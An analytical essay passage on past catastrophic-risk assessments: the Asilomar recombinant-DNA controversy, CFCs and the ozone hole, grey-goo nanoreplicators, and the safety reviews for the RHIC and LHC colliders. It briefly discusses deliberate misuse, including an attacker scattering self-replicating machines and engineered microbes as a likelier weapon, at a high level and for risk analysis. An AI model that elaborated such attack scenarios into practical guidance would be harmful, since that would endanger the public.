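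NIH eased the rules for E. coli in January 1979, two months before the polyoma papers appeared. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the change to the absence of harm in experiments so far. This absence is weak evidence by itself, because researchers had worked under strict containment and most accidental releases of even a dangerous organism might die out by chance. The Falmouth conclusions and the polyoma results were better reasons for easing the rules, and they supported the much larger relaxation of the early 1980s.

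### False alarm or useful delay

The central fear, that these experiments would start an epidemic, was a false alarm. Laboratories around the world went on to do the same kinds of experiment, and none is known to have started one. Their precautions were too light to explain this. But this conclusion applies to experiments with ordinary genes in weak laboratory bacteria, not to the experiments with dangerous pathogens and toxins that the Asilomar participants deferred.

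The false alarm delayed research. The pause lasted about seven months, and many researchers then had to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories. Francis Black of Yale had warned in 1973 that safety spending would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. He thought that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives such research could save. Watson disagreed because the dead might be people with no part in the work. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole process set the field back by two or three years at most.

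Walters still considers much of the caution prudent, because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. An escaped organism might have been impossible to recall, whereas scientists could lift a restriction once they knew more. Rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty often give weight to that difference.

It is less clear that the restrictions helped produce the evidence that allowed NIH to relax them. Fredrickson writes in the memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the actual risks. The polyoma results came four years after the conference, and Anderson and Smith had their K-12 data before it began. The rules were also harder to reverse than the people who wrote them had intended. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they had no clear process for revision, which made proposals to loosen them look like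 attempts to break them. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, was complaining that NIH was relaxing them too slowly.

The decision to begin cautiously therefore looks sound given what people knew in 1974, but the slow relaxation of the rules looks less sound. Scientists could have shortened the delay by starting the worst-case tests during the pause and agreeing in advance which results would justify loosening which rules.

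### What the organisers left out

Containment protects against accidents, but not against someone who wants to make a dangerous organism. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by calling the technology possibly the most potent available for biological warfare, but excluded the subject from discussion. The plasmid panel wanted the final statement to call for an international ban on altering microbes for military use, but the organisers left this out, according to Cobb (2025) in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

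Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* repeats a common explanation, that scientists thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with the problem. Cobb's account makes this hard to accept, at least in Baltimore's case. Baltimore suggested a treaty after the conference, and then learned from an American arms-control official that the existing one covered new weapons. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, which had already begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. Members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

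The conference also gave little time to ethics or to the public's role. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, complained that same year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social implications or the possibility of engineering humans (Inf'OGM, 2025). The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg later wrote that researchers had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Narrowing the agenda probably helped 150 people agree in four days, but it also meant that the people with the most to gain from resuming the research decided which of its risks to discuss.

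### The anniversary reviews of 2025

Fifty years after the conference, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, concluded that the fears expressed at Asilomar "appear to have been greatly overstated". But they called the process a remarkable success because the guidelines changed as scientists learned more. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that regulation did not simply hold research back, and that local rules that grew out of the controversy enabled the commercial biotechnology industry to operate in the Boston area.

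About 300 people attended a new conference at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers invited social scientists, activists and participants from China and the global South, groups that had been largely or wholly absent in 1975. Critics still objected to scientists regulating themselves, and GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) carried an open statement challenging the meeting's democratic legitimacy. There were too many subjects and interests for a single conclusion, so the participants produced 27 "entreaties", each endorsed by at least a tenth of those attending. One condemned biological weapons, and others addressed artificial intelligence in biology and the newer fear of mirror bacteria.

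The meeting also addressed a limit of the 1975 method. Farmers now spread engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres of American farmland, and these bacteria must survive outside a laboratory to be useful. Participants discussed creating environmental safety levels for such releases, modelled on the levels for laboratories. Cobb reports that someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for measuring the risks, and was told it did not.

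## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

While biologists argued about bacteria at Asilomar, chemists were debating whether chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Those who suspected this were right, and the damage over Antarctica was far worse than their models had predicted.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays and blow bubbles into plastic foam, because they don't burn, aren't poisonous in normal use and react with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that these stable gases would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks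 CFCs down, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light there. The same light breaks chlorine atoms off CFC molecules, and the chlorine destroys ozone.

The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave a rule of thumb that each 1% loss of ozone increases ultraviolet light at the ground by about 2%. It also cited a 1982 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that each 1% loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer.

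### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Molina and Rowland proposed a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen and freeing the chlorine. Because the cycle does not use up chlorine, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). The atom stops destroying ozone when it joins a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate.

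Chlorine atoms don't reproduce as bacteria do, so the harm could grow only if people kept releasing more CFCs. But it would continue long after they stopped, because the gases already in the air would keep supplying chlorine for decades.

### Official estimates, 1976 to 1984

Nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone, so estimates of the danger depended on computer models. Rowland and Molina predicted that ozone would decline by 7 to 13% over the next 100 years. The National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the question four times in eight years. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* gives the first estimate, which assumed that CFC emissions would continue at the 1973 rate. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports the second, and NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* reports the last two.

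| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, uncertain by a factor of three either way |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates changed largely because chemists remeasured the rates of the individual reactions. The 1976 panel's range, a factor of three either side of 7%, ran from 2.3% to 21% and included almost all the later figures, so the panel had judged its uncertainty about the known chemistry quite well. But the range did not allow for argument failure, in this case chemistry that nobody had put into the models.

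By 1984 the problem seemed to be shrinking. According to Reason, the predictions had "fluctuated wildly", and the Academy now thought total ozone might even increase. Jacobs notes that a British government report had already called such estimates of doubtful significance. In the mid-1980s CFC manufacturers still argued that regulation should wait for convincing measurements, and that there was time to make them without significant risk. They assumed that ozone loss would be gradual enough to measure before it became serious.

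### The Antarctic ozone hole

In October 1984 a British team led by Joe Farman detected a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica during the southern spring. They first suspected a faulty instrument and delayed releasing the data. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 1985, and that August Donald Heath of NASA showed satellite images that confirmed the hole, which was about as large as the continental United States.

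No model had predicted anything like the 40% loss. That figure describes one region in one season, while the Academy's 2 to 4% was an estimate of the eventual global average, so the two are not directly comparable. The models were most wrong about how fast ozone could disappear and how much of it could disappear in one place.

Early models of ozone depletion had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. The stratosphere is usually too dry for clouds, but in the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent. When the air cools to about −78°C, thin clouds form. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, the compounds that normally hold chlorine in forms that don't destroy ozone, react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. Sunlight returns in spring and splits the gas into chlorine atoms.

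Free oxygen atoms are scarce in this part of the stratosphere, so the cycle that Molina and Rowland described runs slowly there. In the cycle that takes over, two chlorine monoxide molecules join and sunlight breaks up the pair, eventually freeing both chlorine atoms. Because two molecules have to meet, doubling the chlorine monoxide makes this cycle run about four times as fast. Ozone loss is therefore slight until the air is cold enough for clouds to form. Once the sun rises after that, most of the ozone in the affected layer can disappear within weeks.

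The ozone hole forms once a threshold is crossed, but the process has no lasting hysteresis. The polar vortex breaks up by early summer, ozone-rich air flows in from elsewhere, and the hole closes until the next year. If chlorine levels fall, the holes shrink.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in a review of early warnings about many hazards, treats the ozone hole as an example of ignorance rather than uncertainty about how likely an outcome is. Nobody had thought of such a hole as a possibility. The agency calls the hole's discovery essentially serendipitous, since it came from research with another purpose.

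The agency also argues that CFCs showed warning signs from the start. They were new to nature, persisted, and spread everywhere, so any harm they caused would take many years to go away. These signs are useful but easier to recognize in hindsight, because the stability that made CFCs persist also made them safe to use in kitchens. A chemical's persistence indicates how serious a mistake would be, but not how likely one is.

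### Acting before the cause was known

Governments took their first steps with even less evidence. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, when the Academy's estimate stood at about 7%. This and similar bans slowed the growth in CFC use, but by 1980 production was rising again because of demand for foam and refrigeration. In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, negotiators signed the Vienna Convention, which called for research and information sharing, but they failed to agree on any worldwide limits.

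The discovery of the ozone hole made the issue more urgent, but scientists disagreed about what had caused the hole. Some blamed chlorine, while others thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that high solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole from Chile and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, which was strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, two weeks before the researchers announced these results.

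Negotiators could act without knowing what caused the ozone hole because the older theory of gradual global ozone loss already gave them a reason to limit CFCs. The theory was right about the chemicals but did not include the mechanism that did the most visible damage. If the hole had had a natural cause, the case for the treaty would have been weaker, but there would still have been one.

The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This was too little to solve the problem, because halving the release of a gas that lasts for decades only slows its build-up. But the treaty also required governments to review the limits against new scientific evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. They could tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority represented at least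 half of the members' consumption. The new cuts then bound every member without new ratification. The American guidelines for recombinant DNA had lacked any such process. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their date forward to 1996.

### Why action was cheap

Spray cans were the easiest use to change, because manufacturers could switch to pumps or to cheaper propellants such as butane. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and foam was harder. Chemical companies had candidate substitutes in 1987 but little reason to develop them while CFCs were legal and cheap. The Montreal Protocol gave them a reason by guaranteeing a market for substitutes.

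The small number of producers also helped, because governments could negotiate with and monitor a few large firms far more easily than millions of users. Du Pont, the largest producer, had invited CFC makers worldwide to a seminar on the gases' ecology in July 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published. In 1989, fifteen producers from around the world jointly sponsored a study of whether the alternatives were safe. Many of these firms also expected to sell the replacements, so the phase-out cost them less than it would have cost an industry with no replacements to sell.

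Poorer countries received extra time and money. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the treaty's fund for developing countries in 2027–2029, including $360 million of new money. The $695 million is very little for a worldwide programme to change how people cool food and buildings, though it excludes what companies and consumers pay.

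The first substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, hydrochlorofluorocarbons, also destroyed ozone, though less of it. Their successors, hydrofluorocarbons, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to reduce those as well in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

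The low cost of replacing CFCs makes it harder to draw general lessons from the Montreal Protocol. A government needs much less evidence to justify replacing the gas in a spray can than giving up a technology with no substitute.

### Simulating the world without a treaty

People acted to protect the ozone layer and the worst losses never came, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated it in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, using a three-dimensional model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. These interactions matter because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it changes the temperature and winds, which affect how fast the remaining ozone disappears.

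In their "world avoided", production of CFCs and halons (related gases containing bromine, used in fire extinguishers) grows by 3% a year from 1974 to 2065. The team also ran simulations with actual past emissions, with expected future emissions, and with chlorine fixed at its 1960 level.

In the simulated "world avoided", 17% of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67% was gone by 2065. Polar holes lasted all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing by 2058, because changes in circulation had cooled the air there enough to start the kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Someone who monitored only that layer would have seen nothing wrong for nearly 80 years. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

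Growth of 3% a year for 91 years multiplies CFC production by about 15, even though 3% is well below the 12 to 17% a year that Newman and colleagues report for the period before 1974. The scenario also leaves out the 1974 warning and assumes that nobody reacts at any point. The simulation therefore compares everything people did about CFCs with never doing anything. Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would more plausibly have acted later, perhaps in the 1990s or 2000s, after more damage. The treaty's own contribution is the difference between that history and the real one, which is smaller than the difference in the simulation and harder to calculate.

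The model reproduced past ozone levels well, although it slightly overestimated total ozone and its Antarctic vortex was too cold and lasted too long. A simpler two-dimensional model gave similar results. However, the main simulation used sea temperatures fixed in advance, so it left out the warming that so much CFC would have caused. By the 2050s, the simulated atmosphere also contained far more chlorine than has ever been observed, so no measurements can check how the model behaves there. The models of 1984 missed an important mechanism even under much more familiar conditions. The 67% figure is therefore best read as a sign that losses would have been enormous, and the date of the tropical collapse as very uncertain.

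Earlier simulations also showed large ozone losses. In one from 1996, which Newman and colleagues describe, CFCs and related gases grew by 5 to 7% a year, and 10% of global ozone was lost by 1999. The researchers ended the simulation there because their model could not represent how such a large loss would alter the winds.

Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, more recently estimated how large the Antarctic hole of 2026 would have been if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026), he found that it could have covered another 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres, making it roughly 10 to 20% larger. This difference is much less dramatic but easier to trust, because scientists have observed the atmosphere at both chlorine levels.

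The ozone case would count as a prevented catastrophe even without the long simulations. Scientists had already measured severe damage, traced it to chlorine and shown where the chlorine came from. The simulations add an estimate of how much worse the damage could have become.

### Recovery so far

The two most recent Antarctic ozone holes differed sharply. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026). At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, about 5% of the earth's surface. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and notes that the loss of ozone inside it was less severe than in the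 record holes of 10 or 20 years ago.

Weather causes most of the year-to-year variation in the Antarctic ozone hole, so the size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of whether the 1987 Montreal Protocol is working. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better guide. It has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In their 2022 scientific assessment, WMO and the UN Environment Programme projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Full recovery over Antarctica would then come nearly 80 years after the treaty.

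The ozone layer could recover later than those dates. Factories still use some ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products, and more of these chemicals escape than scientists had expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research that found these leaks and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

Unexpected emissions are also hard to trace where there are few instruments. The treaty's members discussed building more monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, when they met in Kigali in November 2026. They acknowledged that the gaps matter but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

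## Self-replicating nanomachines

In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a hazard that, unlike CFCs, would make more of itself. His book *Engines of Creation* proposed "assemblers", machines smaller than a bacterium that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into precise positions. With suitable instructions and raw materials, an assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler warned that tough machines of this kind, able to feed on almost any living thing, could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) called this the "grey goo" problem, although the machines would not have to be grey or gooey.

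### Drexler's arithmetic

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reproduces Drexler's calculation. He estimated that a replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, 100 million of them for a simple computer, but allowed for a billion as a safety margin. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also replicated, the population would double 36 times and reach 2³⁶, more than 68 billion.

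If most of its atoms are carbon, a billion-atom machine weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The earth weighs about 2¹³⁸ times as much, so if one machine and its copies kept doubling in number, they would reach the earth's weight after about 138 doublings, which take 38 hours. Drexler knew that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

Some bacteria already divide every 15 to 20 minutes, about as fast as Drexler's machine, and they have not buried the planet. They run out of food, meet the wrong temperature or acidity, or get eaten. A short doubling time therefore says little by itself about how much harm a replicator can do. The danger came from Drexler's other assumptions, that the machine could eat almost anything and that nothing could stop it. (Living replicators that lack natural enemies are the concern behind mirror bacteria.)

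### What would limit the growth

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to calculate what would limit such machines. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy. The nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre, while the natural radioactivity of rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, but there are only about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of it, 23% of which is carbon. Machines built mainly of carbon could therefore total about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, a five-billionth of the mass of the earth.

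This ceiling rules out machines that outweigh the earth, but machines that reached it would still have consumed every living thing. Lowering the ceiling by a factor of five billion removes only 32 doublings, so the machines would reach it in 29 hours instead of 38. To test an exponential claim against a physical ceiling, an assessor has to find where growth must stop and then estimate how much harm would have occurred by that point.

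A machine that can digest only one kind of material poses a very different risk. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from such simple replicators, and gave the example of one that eats road tar and tyre rubber. The world's road asphalt weighs about 0.6% as much as its living matter. Losing the asphalt would be an economic disaster, but people would survive.

Most of the other limits that Freitas examined only slow the machines down:

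| Limit | Freitas's estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon and fuel | At most 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines from all living matter | Caps the damage, but only at the loss of the biosphere |
| Regrowth | Nature can replace roughly 0.4 to 10% of living matter a year | Holds back only machines that eat more slowly than this |
| Scarce elements | A shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long | Slows growth |
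| Speed of spread | 30 days on the wind from one site, 6 hours from 10,000 sites | Slows growth |
| Waste heat | About 20 months if the earth is to warm by no more than 4°C | Slows growth |

The shortage of sulphur would lengthen Drexler's 29 hours to about 50 days, unless someone designed a machine that needed less of it. The limit on spread protects much better against an accident than against an attack, because a laboratory leak starts in one place, while an attacker could scatter machines around the world. Growth after an accidental release would also be slower than exponential, because machines in the middle of a patch would have used up the material around them and only those at the edge could multiply.

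Freitas relied mainly on waste heat. Chemical construction with carbon-rich materials gives off about 100 million joules per kilogram, so machines that consumed the biosphere quickly would heat the earth. A hotter surface radiates more heat into space, so Freitas could calculate how fast the machines could work at any given temperature. If they kept the warming to about 4°C, roughly what he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately, they would need 20 months to consume the biosphere.

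The 20-month estimate is probably too long. If the Earth's surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ extra watts, or 5 × 10²³ joules over 20 months. Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning every living thing would release only about 10²³ joules. If living matter were the machines' only fuel, they could finish in about four months without warming the surface by more than 4°C. That is still far longer than 29 hours, but it leaves much less time to invent a defence than 20 months would.

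Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring appeared to allow early detection in all the scenarios he examined, but his own figures for airborne machines make this doubtful. These machines would take their carbon from carbon dioxide and their energy from sunlight, and might copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Their exponential growth would end when they blocked out the sun, so this limit, too, would come too late. Instruments can detect a 1% dimming of sunlight, but the machines would go from blocking 1% of it to blocking all of it in 3.5 hours, leaving aside the time they would need to spread. Detecting them when they were a million times scarcer than at 1% dimming would extend the warning only to about 14 hours.

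Freitas proposed removing airborne replicators with other nanomachines, which would not copy themselves and would sweep the atmosphere with fine nets. One sweep would take about 24 hours. Nobody knew how to build the sweepers, and they would have to be ready in advance. But the airborne replicators would be very difficult to design too, because air contains almost none of the silicon, sulphur and other elements that existing designs used.

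### Bill Joy's call to give up the technology

Freitas was partly responding to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so people could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines were more dangerous than earlier inventions because they could copy themselves, and that individuals or small groups might soon be able to make them.

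In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not happened by 2020. Physicists had earlier convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when one of them told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit components, had become practical. This was weak evidence for assemblers, because a molecular switch cannot collect raw materials or build another switch.

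Drexler had suggested defending the biosphere with a nanotechnological shield, a kind of artificial immune system. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He saw relinquishment, or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as the only realistic alternative. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons.

The same precedent also weakens his argument, because the treaty did not end the secret Soviet programme. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* similarly argues that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. But Joy and his critics disagreed less than this suggests. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, while computer simulations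 of them continued. The dispute was mainly over how much of the research leading up to such machines was too dangerous to do.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the machine at the center of the debate was impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need several tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

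Drexler replied in an open letter, which appears with three further letters between the two men in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already do precise chemistry without them. His assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that the enzymes we know work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. He added that if Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

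Drexler then described a factory in which conveyors and positioning arms bring molecules together at the right place and angle, which he said would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that he expected very few reactions to work reliably. He ended by accusing Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". Nearly half of the school essays he had recently read on nanotechnology assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

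Smalley had found the weakest point in the proposal. In the letters, Drexler offered general principles and referred him to a 1992 book, but he did not give a sequence of reactions that would build an assembler. But Smalley went too far in treating the lack of a working method as proof that the idea could never work. Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself in water, and it is still an open question whether very different machinery could copy itself too.

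Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) takes a position between the two. It accepts that Drexler's machines break no physical law, but points out that at the nanoscale, surrounding molecules constantly jostle every part and surfaces stick together. Living cells have evolved to exploit both effects, whereas rigid gears and bearings would have to work despite them. Grey goo would have to outperform living cells, which the article considered unrealistic for at least 20 years. That forecast has held up better than Joy's. The article also suggests that engineers may never improve on evolution, but this is more speculative, because evolution can only modify what already exists.

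Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were meanwhile studying nanotechnology for the government. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at one of their workshops thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report, in July 2004, made the more careful claim that there was no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. It gave more attention to whether tiny particles already in use might be toxic.

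### Factories that people have to feed

In the same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that nobody needed runaway replicators, because fixed factories would make products more simply and efficiently, but they did not withdraw the claim that such replicators were physically possible. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from more serious issues, such as strategic competition between countries.

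These factories could still multiply exponentially, since one of their products could be another factory. But people would have to supply each new one with purified chemicals, power and instructions, so a factory that escaped from its owner would have a reproduction number of zero. A free-living replicator would also have to find and digest its own food, power itself and survive the weather. These abilities would make it harder to design without helping a manufacturer. The factories' dependence on people for supplies is a safeguard, which would weaken if someone connected a factory to equipment that made its raw materials from air and sunlight.

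This argument adds a useful test to those of Freitas and Smalley. An assessor can ask whether a feared replicator exists or there is a known way to make it, what would feed it, what would stop it, and whether anyone needs to build it. In 1975 the altered *E. coli* already existed, the human gut could feed it, and hundreds of biologists had good reasons to make it. The case for its safety depended only on what would stop it, which scientists could test by experiment. Grey goo threatened far more harm, but it did not exist, there was no known way to make it, and nobody needed to build it. It was therefore reasonable to restrict the bacteria first, and to respond to grey goo with study and a ban on foraging machines, which nobody had yet built.

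### Deliberate construction

Someone who wanted to cause destruction would not need a commercial motive. Freitas describes an attacker who scatters machines widely, lets them multiply unnoticed and then switches them all from copying themselves to killing. By then, defenders who had not prepared would have lost most of their advantages. He recommends using infrared satellites and sampling land, sea and air to look for the machines while they are still multiplying.

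An attacker would still have to solve the engineering problems that Smalley raised, and then work out how the machines would forage and survive. Freitas thought that machines able to consume the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise purely by accident, and could emerge only after a long and purposeful effort or from deliberate experiments in artificial life. An attacker could save time by starting from a microbe, which already feeds and copies itself. Engineered organisms are therefore a more plausible weapon than nanomachines for the foreseeable future.

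Researchers have made new kinds of replicator since 2020, but none that could live independently. In 2021 American researchers showed that clusters of frog cells could sweep loose cells into piles, which grew into new clusters. The researchers had to provide the loose cells, and each line died out within a few generations. In 2023 another group made DNA devices that assembled copies of themselves from prepared strands, while the experimenters controlled the temperature and ultraviolet light. Both kinds of replicator need people for every cycle of copying, as Phoenix and Drexler's factories would. A machine that found its own materials and energy outside a laboratory would be a reason to reassess the risk, even if it copied itself slowly.

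## Particle colliders and the risk of destroying the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was finishing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter headed "Black holes at Brookhaven". The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make a black hole, but he raised the possibility of a speck of "strange" matter that converts whatever it touches into more of the same. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal fight over colliders, notes that Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but that questions about RHIC's safety still spread in the media.

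Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to assess the danger. They published their findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. In 2008 the European laboratory CERN faced similar questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which mostly collides protons at much higher energies than RHIC.

### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

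Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If so, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might turn nuclei into more strange matter.

Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, lumps of it (strangelets) as small as a nucleus would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make one, and that strangelet would have to be negatively charged. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and gather electrons, so it would behave like a harmless atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. A bigger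 strangelet has more quarks that can capture electrons, so its mass would grow exponentially. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might eventually compress the planet into a ball 100 metres in radius.

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might cause vacuum decay by pushing a tiny region into a lower one. The resulting bubble would destroy everything it reached, and it would expand at about the speed of light, so no signal could outrun it to give a warning. This is a tipping point rather than exponential growth, since the bubble's volume would increase with the cube of time.

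At RHIC, even on assumptions that favour disaster, gravity would be 10²² times too weak to make a black hole. But in some theories space has extra dimensions, and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once, through the process that Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. A black hole that somehow did not evaporate would grow by swallowing matter, and could grow faster than exponentially. Under ordinary gravity, the rate at which it gains mass rises with the square of its mass, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The starting mass matters a great deal, however, and it would be very small.

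### The natural-experiment argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, and some have far more energy than any collider can provide. They have hit planets and stars for billions of years. A natural-experiment argument uses this record to show that an experiment is safe. If N natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/N. An experiment with n collisions of the same kind then carries a risk of at most about n/N.

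Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this argument to vacuum decay in 1983. A bubble that formed anywhere close enough for its effects to have reached us would have destroyed us, so all the collisions in that region count as evidence. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that there have been about 10⁴⁷ for iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the upper bound on the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay in that time is 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so counting only gold weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

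Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon to assess the risk from strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere to absorb cosmic rays, and its surface contains plenty of iron. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there at or above the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

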